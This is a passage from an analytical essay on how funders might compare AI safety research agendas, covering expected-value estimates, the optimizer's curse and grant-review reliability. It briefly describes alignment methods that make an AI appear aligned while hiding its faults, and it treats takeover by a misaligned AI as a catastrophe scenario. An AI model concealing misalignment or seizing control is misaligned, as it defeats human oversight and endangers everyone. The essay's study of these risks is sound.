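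Estimates given as a proportion of the remaining risk can't be compared across these plans. A tenth of the risk is 7.5 percentage points under Plan E and 0.7 under Plan A. The same research could easily remove a much larger proportion of the risk under Plan A, where people would use it.

### When safety research does harm

A shared scale has to include negative numbers because research can do harm. Critics of brain emulation, for example, fear that partial results would speed up AI. A funder can measure harm in the same unit as benefit and subtract it, but the same piece of research may help in one future and do damage in another.

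Martin explains how this could happen to ordinary safety work. A technique that isn't good enough can still make an AI look aligned. If it also makes the AI more useful, as training on human feedback does, companies have more reason to build and sell the system while its faults stay hidden. Suppose a method for supervising AI is worth nothing at levels 1 to 3, 0.5 points at levels 4 to 7, and −0.5 points at levels 8 to 10, where it only conceals the problem.

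| Probability of | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1–3 | 40% | 20% |
| Levels 4–7 | 40% | 30% |
| Levels 8–10 | 20% | 50% |
| Expected value of the method | +0.1 points | −0.1 points |

Even if neither is mistaken about the method, the optimist should fund the work and the pessimist should pay to prevent it. Martin summarizes the resulting disagreement as "everyone more optimistic about alignment than me is just working on capabilities".

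Olah's answer to the uncertainty was to support any method that goes beyond what the field already does, would not otherwise get done, and reduces risk in some scenarios. This rule is good for finding neglected work but too generous for deciding what to fund, because it counts the scenarios where a method helps and ignores those where it does harm. The pessimist in the example could follow it and make a catastrophe more likely. Martin, who finds Olah's framing very useful, ends by asking readers whether this part of it is correct.

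### Bets that need each other

Adding up the value of separate bets gives the wrong total when one depends on another. Suppose a gatekeeper needs both a verifier and a mathematical theory of how to model the world, and each project has an independent 20% chance of success. The chance that both succeed is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If the verification and theory teams each claim credit for the full 4%, a funder who adds the claims gets 8%, twice the true figure.

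Each claim is correct in a sense. If both projects are funded, cancelling either one loses the whole 4%. But if neither is funded, funding only one gains nothing. Crediting each team with 2% makes the total correct and divides credit fairly between equal partners, but it misleads a funder who can afford only one project. The funder should evaluate the two projects as a single bet, with a 4% chance of success and their combined cost.

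Projects that are substitutes are worth less together than the sum of their separate values. If either of two projects could solve the same problem alone, and each has an independent 20% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one succeeds is 36%. The first adds 20 percentage points to the chance of a solution and the second adds 16.

Independence is often a poor assumption, too. Suppose enhancement and emulation can each succeed only during a long halt to AI development. The halt has a 40% chance, and if it happens, each has a 50% chance of success. Each then succeeds 20% of the time overall, just like the projects above, but the chance that both succeed is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10%, and the chance that at least one does is 30%. A funder who funds both in case one fails gets less protection than if the two were independent.

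In principle, estimating the value of whole portfolios would solve this problem. The four families allow only 16 combinations, including funding none, so a funder could consider them all. The 76 areas ranked in the 2025 expert survey allow about 7.6 × 10²², but a funder would need to examine only a tiny fraction of these because most areas probably have little effect on one another. A published comparison could give each agenda's value with nothing else funded, then list the few others that would substantially raise or lower it.

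### Whether all catastrophes are equally bad

Microdooms are supposed to let people agree about risk while disagreeing about how much the future is worth. That works only if every catastrophe counted is about equally bad. Most lists of catastrophes include both human extinction and a takeover by an AI that then spreads through space, and under some assumptions about the wider universe, one is much worse than the other.

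The Existence Neutrality Hypothesis, the basis of a set of 2025 estimates, is an extreme example. According to the hypothesis, little value would be lost if humanity never settled space, because alien civilisations would eventually use most of the same resources about as well. The estimates assume that aliens would recover 84% of the resources and get 90% as much value from each unit, or roughly 75% of the value humanity could expect to create. They assign a value of 1 to a future with aligned AI and 0 to a future in which a misaligned AI settles space.

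In the optimistic scenario, a civilisation from Earth that settles space has a two-thirds chance of being aligned. Its expected value is therefore 0.67, and aliens who replaced it would produce 75% of that, or 0.5. The next table gives the estimated value of changing each probability by the same small amount. Under the current goal, effort is split between survival and alignment.

| Goal | No aliens replace us | Aliens recover 75% of the value |
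|---|---|---|
| Make it likelier that a civilisation from Earth survives and settles space | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Stop a misaligned AI from settling space | 0 | 0.50 |
| Make that civilisation likelier to be aligned, if it settles space | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The current goal of AI safety, survival and alignment together | 0.83 | 0.58 |

Preventing extinction loses three quarters of its value, while containing a misaligned AI goes from having no value to being half as valuable as aligning it. Alignment still ranks highest, as it does in a pessimistic scenario and after an adjustment that treats probabilities near 0 or 1 as harder to change.

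If an aligned future is worth 1, the optimistic figures imply that extinction loses 0.5 and a misaligned AI that settles space loses the full 1, so one microdoom of the second kind is as bad as two of the first. In the pessimistic scenario, aligned civilisations are so rare that the aliens would probably fail at alignment too, which makes the two kinds almost equally bad. Anyone who cares mainly about people alive today would ignore the aliens and might reasonably count both outcomes as the death of everyone.

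The inputs are too uncertain to guide a grant. The speculative 80% range for alien efficiency runs from a quarter of ours to twice ours. With the 84% recovery rate, aliens would produce between 21% and 168% of the value that humanity could, and at the upper end humanity's survival would have negative expected value. The 84% also depends on a disputed theory of how a person's choices relate to those of identical copies elsewhere. Still, the exercise shows how a funder can handle disagreement over values. A comparison of alignment agendas could report changes in extinction risk and takeover risk separately and let readers weigh them.

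For the four families, separating the two kinds of risk would matter most when a bet moves risk from one column to the other. For example, a verified power grid might help people survive an AI they had failed to align but do little to stop that AI from spreading elsewhere. If the two kinds of risk fall in the same proportion for every bet, the weights don't affect the ranking.

### How fast the figures go out of date

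Even good conditional estimates would need frequent revision. For example, respondents to the 2025 survey rated the tractability of formal verification before AI could do much of that work.

Since then, machine-checked proofs have become much easier to produce. In early 2026 a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used data-compression program, into Lean and proved the code correct for every possible input. De Moura (2026), the language's chief architect, says in the talk *Lean* that people had not expected this to be possible yet. In September Anthropic's agents took 11 days to write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ* when *n* is above 2. By November they could do it in 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. The start-up Axiom Math has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, a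 proof that runs to tens of thousands of pages.

If everyone in the 2025 survey now rated the tractability of formal verification one point higher, its promise score would rise from 11.8 to 15.6 and its rank from 54th to about 24th. Other areas would move too, since AI also helps people run experiments and write software tests.

But a proof that takes less work to produce can still prove the wrong thing. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates this with two lines of code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean accepts them as a well-formed statement, but the statement is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Real cases are harder to check. The Lean statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the post's author had not met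 anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. Of 290 OpenAI results released in October with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

Mathematicians have some protection against wrong statements, because a false statement has no valid proof. The successful proof of the classification is therefore good evidence that its definitions are right. Safety specifications lack this protection, because omitting a requirement makes them easier to satisfy. If engineers forget to require that a grid controller keep a hospital's power on, the proof becomes easier to complete than it should be.

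This limits how much cheaper proofs can help formal methods. Suppose proofs make up 80% of a project's cost, and writing and auditing the world model and specification make up the rest. Even if proofs became free, the same money would buy only five times as much verified work. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, are optimistic about what AI can contribute, but warn that a rush to formalise everything is more likely to do lasting damage than good. The gain is even less certain for agent foundations. AI can presumably save theorists a lot of time on proofs, but a correct theorem about a badly chosen definition of agency may not describe any real AI.

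The same progress could leave less time for biological bets. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

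Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on the assessment, goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, arguing that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That would make nearly every slow bet worthless unless governments stopped the process. Even a steady acceleration matters to people who had expected a long wait. If AGI was 30 years away at the old pace, it is 15 years away at double the pace and about 21 at 1.4 times. An enhanced child born next year would be in secondary school in 15 years and might just be starting research in 21.

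In the timing example, the two changes together can reverse a ranking that neither would reverse alone. A funder who gives early arrival a 50% chance initially prefers enhancement, by 0.5 points to 0.2.

| What changes | Formal methods | Human enhancement |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 points | 0.5 points |
| Cheaper proofs double the value of formal methods | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Early arrival becomes 70% likely | 0.2 points | 0.3 points |
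| Both | 0.4 points | 0.3 points |

Faster AI progress can raise or lower the value of these bets. It can reduce the counterfactual impact of funding formal methods, as when ARIA's largest planned award lost its purpose because companies were about to do much of the same work. AI might also make emulation cheaper by correcting maps of the brain, a job that now needs billions of dollars' worth of human labour for a single mouse. If faster progress frightens governments into a long halt on AI development, enhancement and emulation could become more valuable than they were before.

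## Whether the chances of long shots can be estimated well enough to rank them

Even if everyone accepted points of catastrophe risk as the unit, someone would still have to estimate the numbers. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who worked on Truthful AI, argues that funders already judge the chances whenever they choose between projects, and that writing down a figure at least lets colleagues dispute it. Critics reply that nobody has enough experience of one-off research, such as the first brain emulation, to tell a 2% chance from a 0.02% chance. With errors that large, a funder who picks the agenda with the highest estimate may mostly be picking the one whose chances were most overestimated.

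### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) made this worry precise. Suppose three projects are all worthless, and an analyst's estimate of each is wrong by a random amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three is 0.85 on average, so an analyst who picks that project should expect to be disappointed by that amount. The expected disappointment rises to about 1.0 with four projects and 2.4 with 76, the number of research areas ranked in the 2025 expert survey.

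The problem is smaller when the projects really differ in value. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best of the three 73% of the time and the expected disappointment is 0.54. The original paper reported 0.22 because of a simulation error that Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected.

The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse makes people too hopeful about the option they choose, but doesn't mean they chose badly. If every estimate is equally unreliable, the highest one is still the best guess. But people know much more about some alignment agendas than others, and when estimates differ in reliability, the highest one may not be the best guess.

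The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulated choosing among 30 imaginary charity projects by their estimated effects. The true effects all came from the same distribution, with a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 lives for 15 "grounded" projects and 200 for 15 "speculative" ones. Over ten thousand runs, a speculative project had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and choosing by the highest estimate was wrong in about 70% of runs. A funder who ignored the speculative projects would have saved nearly twice as many lives.

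Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards a prior guess, meaning what the analyst would have expected before studying the project:

adjusted value = *w* × estimate + (1 − *w*) × prior guess

*w* = 1 ÷ [1 + (spread of errors ÷ spread of true values)²]

In the simulation, *w*, the weight given to a project's estimate, is 0.8 for grounded projects and 0.2 for speculative ones. With a prior guess of zero, a speculative project's estimate must be four times a grounded project's for the two to tie. After this correction, the simulated funder chose correctly about 75% of the time.

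A real funder doesn't know the spread of the true values or the spread of the errors, because the estimates mix the two. titotal warns that a bad correction could make the estimates worse, and describes a rougher one that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, uses for deworming programmes. GiveWell multiplies the estimated benefit by 0.13, because the evidence comes almost entirely from follow-ups to a single experiment. No alignment agenda has even one experiment showing that it makes catastrophe less likely.

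### Karnofsky's case against literal estimates

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, made a related argument in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He compares a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Taken literally, the averages favour the new restaurant, but the older one is clearly the safer choice. He also imagines someone who could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but who would have to let the child drown if they took literally their own wild guess that spending the $1,000 on medical research would save two lives.

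His formula is equivalent to Smith and Winkler's. He applies it to a claim that an action is worth *X*, where the error could easily be as large as *X*. If the values of ordinary actions have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the adjusted value is *X* ÷ (*X*² + 1). That gives 0.5 for a claim of 1, about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and 0.01 for a claim of 100, so exaggerating an unsupported claim lowers its adjusted value. This is his answer to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands $10 and threatens enormous harm if refused. Assuming that the threat is 99.99% likely to be empty doesn't help, because the stranger can always threaten something worse.

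Karnofsky didn't want people to rely on the formula in practice. He thought they could rarely put sensible numbers on the two spreads, and that his intuition drew on far more information than he could write down. He argued that when a formula is too rough, the loss in accuracy outweighs the gain in transparency.

In the comments on GiveWell's post, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that raw estimates need adjusting but denied that normal or log-normal distributions suit extreme cases such as Pascal's mugging. Jonah S. objected that the true values of charities plausibly differ by many powers of ten, and that people often fail to grasp such differences intuitively. Dario Amodei, who had worked out the mathematics for the post and later co-founded Anthropic, mostly sided with Karnofsky. He compared explicit expected-value calculations to explaining the Second World War by simulating every particle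 on Earth. He also thought that people would learn little from a detailed model of a future technological danger until they understood the danger well enough to act.

Jonah S.'s objection is serious for alignment agendas, because two agendas described as "long shots" can differ a hundredfold in their chances of success. Leaving out the numbers doesn't avoid the optimizer's curse. titotal points out that ranking projects by gut feeling still relies on a fallible estimate, and Coverage Critic (2019) makes the same point about informal reasoning.

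*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a reply to Karnofsky, objects to his prior. In his charts, the estimate is ten standard deviations above what he expected beforehand. A bell curve makes a value that high about 10²² times less likely than an average one, so he had practically ruled it out before seeing any evidence. The reply also warns that if researchers have already lowered their estimates because most research fails, a funder who lowers them again for the same reason will undervalue the work.

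Shrinking estimates toward the typical value should also raise low ones. djbinder's figure for brain emulation was 0.03 basis points for $100 million. If a typical agenda would achieve much more with the same money, the best guess for emulation is somewhat above 0.03.

### An example in powers of ten

If the values of research agendas differ by powers of ten, it makes sense to shrink the exponents of the estimates rather than the estimates themselves. Suppose agendas vary around the median with a standard deviation of one power of ten, so that about two thirds are worth between a tenth of the median and ten times the median. An analyst estimates that agenda A is worth 100 times the median, with a standard error of two powers of ten. Agenda B costs the same and is estimated at 10 times the median, with a standard error of half a power of ten.

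| | Agenda A | Agenda B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 100 = 10² | 10 = 10¹ |
| Weight on the estimate, *w* | 1 ÷ (1 + 2²) = 0.2 | 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5²) = 0.8 |
| Median after shrinking | 10^0.4 = 2.5 | 10^0.8 = 6.3 |
| Remaining variance | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Mean after shrinking | 21 | 11 |

The means keep their order even though the medians swap. For a distribution like this, the mean is 10^(*m* + 1.15*v*), where *m* is the shrunken power, *v* is the remaining variance and 1.15 is half the natural logarithm of 10. For A, the mean is 10^(0.4 + 0.92), or about 21. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* makes the same point against Karnofsky, who had written that his argument would carry over to values distributed this way.

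Agenda B is better than agenda A about two times in three, but A has twice the expected value because of its long upper tail. A has roughly a 4% chance of being worth more than 100 times the typical agenda, and that chance accounts for about 60% of its expected value. Ranking long shots by expected value therefore depends largely on how likely the most extreme successes are, and there is the least evidence about those.

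This can produce odd results. An agenda that nobody has studied has a median of 1, by definition, but a mean of 14. The analyst's fairly reliable finding that B is worth about ten times the typical agenda therefore lowers B's mean from 14 to 11. A funder who ranked agendas by their means would choose an unstudied agenda over B.

The order of the means also depends on assumptions that nobody has tested:

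| Assumption | Mean for A | Mean for B |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 21 | 11 |
| Agendas differ half as much (a standard deviation of half a power of ten) | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| No agenda can be worth more than 50 times the typical one | 9.4 | 10.1 |

Under the second assumption, B is ahead because extreme successes are much rarer. B leads whenever the standard deviation is below about 0.8 powers of ten. The third assumption limits how much an agenda can be worth, because no agenda can cut a risk below zero. If the total risk is 10 percentage points and the typical agenda removes 0.2, even a perfect agenda is worth only 50 times as much as the typical one. If the typical agenda removes only 0.01 points, the limit is 1,000 times and A stays ahead.

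The means are still the right quantity for a funder who wants to reduce risk as much as possible on average. But a published ranking should show how much of each mean comes from the tail and what the author assumed about the spread. In a case like this one, studying A before funding it may be better. If the funder could learn A's true value first, they would find B the better buy about three times in four, and their expected result would rise from 21 to 27. Even an imperfect study would help. Karnofsky gives more weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support, and the formula does too. Four independent estimates of 100 would halve A's error and raise its median from 2.5 to 10.

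### Problems of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt has a method for estimating the chance of solving a problem when nobody knows how hard it is, even to within a power of ten. He supposes that a problem is completely solved once total spending reaches some unknown threshold, and not solved at all before then. Since the threshold could be almost anywhere, he assumes each doubling of spending has the same chance of reaching it, up to some limit.

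Let *z* be the total spent so far, *y* a much larger total, and *p* the chance of a solution by the time spending reaches *y*. One more pound then adds *p* ÷ [*z* × ln(*y*/*z*)] to the chance of success. To turn this into a value, Cotton-Barratt asks how much sooner the solution would arrive. If people spend *R* a year on the problem and a solution would bring benefits of *B* a year, the result is

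expected benefit per pound = *p* × *B* ÷ [*R* × ln(*y*/*z*)]

His example is nuclear fusion. He guesses that the world spends $5 billion a year on it, that a solution would be worth $1,000 billion a year, and that there is a 50% chance of success by the time total spending is 100 times what it is now. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so each extra dollar brings an expected benefit of 0.5 × 1,000 ÷ (5 × 4.6), or about $22.

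The formula assumes that other funders don't react, that funding grows at a steady rate, and that a solution arrives all at once and has the same present value whenever it comes. Cotton-Barratt thought such simplifications would usually make the answer wrong by a factor of no more than two or three.

One advantage of the method is that the hardest guess, how much more work the problem needs, goes inside a logarithm. Someone who thinks fusion needs 10,000 times the spending so far, instead of 100 times, gets half the value rather than a hundredth. But much of the dispute about long shots is over *p*, the chance of the work ever succeeding, which is outside the logarithm. If one person gives agent foundations a 20% chance of ever working and another gives it 0.2%, their answers differ by a factor of 100.

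Unlike fusion, alignment also has a deadline. A theory of agency is worthless if it arrives after a catastrophe, so the relevant figure is total spending by the time AGI arrives. Suppose an agenda has received £100m so far and has a 20% chance of success by the time it has received £10bn. If nobody else spends anything before AGI arrives, another £1m adds 0.2 ÷ (100 × 4.6), or 0.04 percentage points, to the chance of success. If others will bring the total to £1bn, the same £1m adds only a tenth as much. A funder who ignored this future spending would overestimate the effect tenfold, an error well outside Cotton-Barratt's factor of two or three.

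The threshold model probably suits agent foundations best, since a crucial idea could be found with fairly little money or not at all. It suits emulation much less well, because mapping a brain takes a large, predictable amount of work, and Cotton-Barratt notes that the model fails for problems that include such work. Until mapping gets much cheaper, spending another million pounds on it has almost no chance of completing an emulation, although the money might do a lot of good if it went towards developing cheaper methods.

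### What grant reviewers can predict

A funder can measure part of the error in a set of judgements by asking several people to judge the same proposals. Studies of grant review often report an intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications rather than disagreement between reviewers. It ranges from 0 to 1 and, if the reviewers' errors are independent, equals the *w* in Smith and Winkler's formula.

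Agreement between grant reviewers is often poor. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites correlations of 0.18 to 0.37 for nine programmes at the US National Science Foundation and 0.38 to 0.55 for six research areas at the Austrian Science Fund. At a correlation of 0.2, the errors in the scores are twice as spread out as the true differences between proposals, the same ratio as for titotal's speculative projects. A funder should then move each score four fifths of the way towards the average.

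Some of the low figures exaggerate how much reviewers disagree. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* reports that earlier studies found correlations between 0.00 and 0.50, but several looked only at strong applications, such as the top 18%, which are hard to tell apart. Across the full range of applications, agreement was around 0.6. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of a large European Union scheme, found generally very high agreement, perhaps partly because most of the proposals were good.

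Reviewers seem to be better at spotting bad applications than at choosing among good ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers made the same funding judgment on 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. A panel might therefore be good at removing hopeless alignment projects but unable to rank the rest.

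Reviewers who agree can all be wrong in the same direction. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes an analysis of 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health. Among funded projects, a review score one standard deviation below average was associated with 15% fewer citations and 14% fewer patents. A reanalysis found that this predictive power came from the top 2% of scores. In the rest of the top 20%, where most funding cut-offs fall, scores predicted almost nothing. If two grants in the top 20% differed in success, the scores would rank them correctly about 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

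These reviewers had an easier job than anyone comparing alignment agendas, because they were judging work in established fields and the results, such as papers and patents, were easy to count. But projects that have already won funding tend to be alike, while alignment agendas may differ in value by a factor of 100 or more. Even quite noisy judgements can detect differences that large.

Choosing different reviewers may not improve agreement much. In *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026), Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders to see whether agreement depended on factors such as the reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another. They found several statistically significant relationships, but most were small.

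### Who could judge all four families

Probably nobody is an expert on all four families. That would require understanding proof software, decision theory, embryo genetics and brain imaging, as well as how AI companies and governments are likely to behave. A panel could cover these subjects between its members. *Registered report protocol*, the published plan for the Norwegian study, points out that some disagreement on a panel is desirable because its members know different things.

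Specialists know facts that outsiders miss. For example, a verification engineer may not know how much of a brain map people still have to correct by hand. But specialists have usually chosen their field partly because they think it will work, and in the 2025 survey they also chose which areas to rate. They aren't always optimistic, though, as MIRI's verdict on its own research push shows. Expertise also doesn't reliably increase agreement. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of more expert reviewers differed slightly more in their scores than less expert pairs.

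Using a separate panel of specialists for each family could make the optimizer's curse worse. If a single panel overrates every agenda by a factor of ten, their order doesn't change, but with separate panels, the most optimistic one can put its whole family first. If the four families are equally valuable and each panel's shared error has a standard deviation of one power of ten, the top-ranked family will typically look about 11 times as valuable as it is. Adding more neuroscientists to the emulation panel won't help if they share the same optimism.

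A funder could reduce this problem by having every panel also value the same few reference projects. Sempere's researchers did this, although their ratios still differed enormously. If the emulation panel values a standard safety test at ten times what the verification panel does, the funder can divide all of the emulation panel's figures by ten. This corrects for general optimism but not for favouritism towards a panel's own field, because the safety test belongs to neither panel's field. To detect favouritism, each panel would also need to value the other families.

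It would also help to put different questions to different experts. Neuroscientists are the best people to ask whether a team can build an emulation for £500m, but they have no special knowledge of whether a halt to AI development would last long enough for anyone to use the emulation. A single group could answer the political questions for all four families, so that disagreements about politics aren't mistaken for differences between neuroscience and mathematics.

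Panels could also build a track record by forecasting results due within a year or two. They should forecast intermediate steps with middling chances, such as whether a team will halve the cost of tracing a cubic millimetre of brain, because forecasts of long shots take far too long to check. If a panel correctly gives 100 projects a 1% chance each, there is still a 37% chance that none succeeds, and the panel would most likely see the same result if the true chances were only 0.01%.
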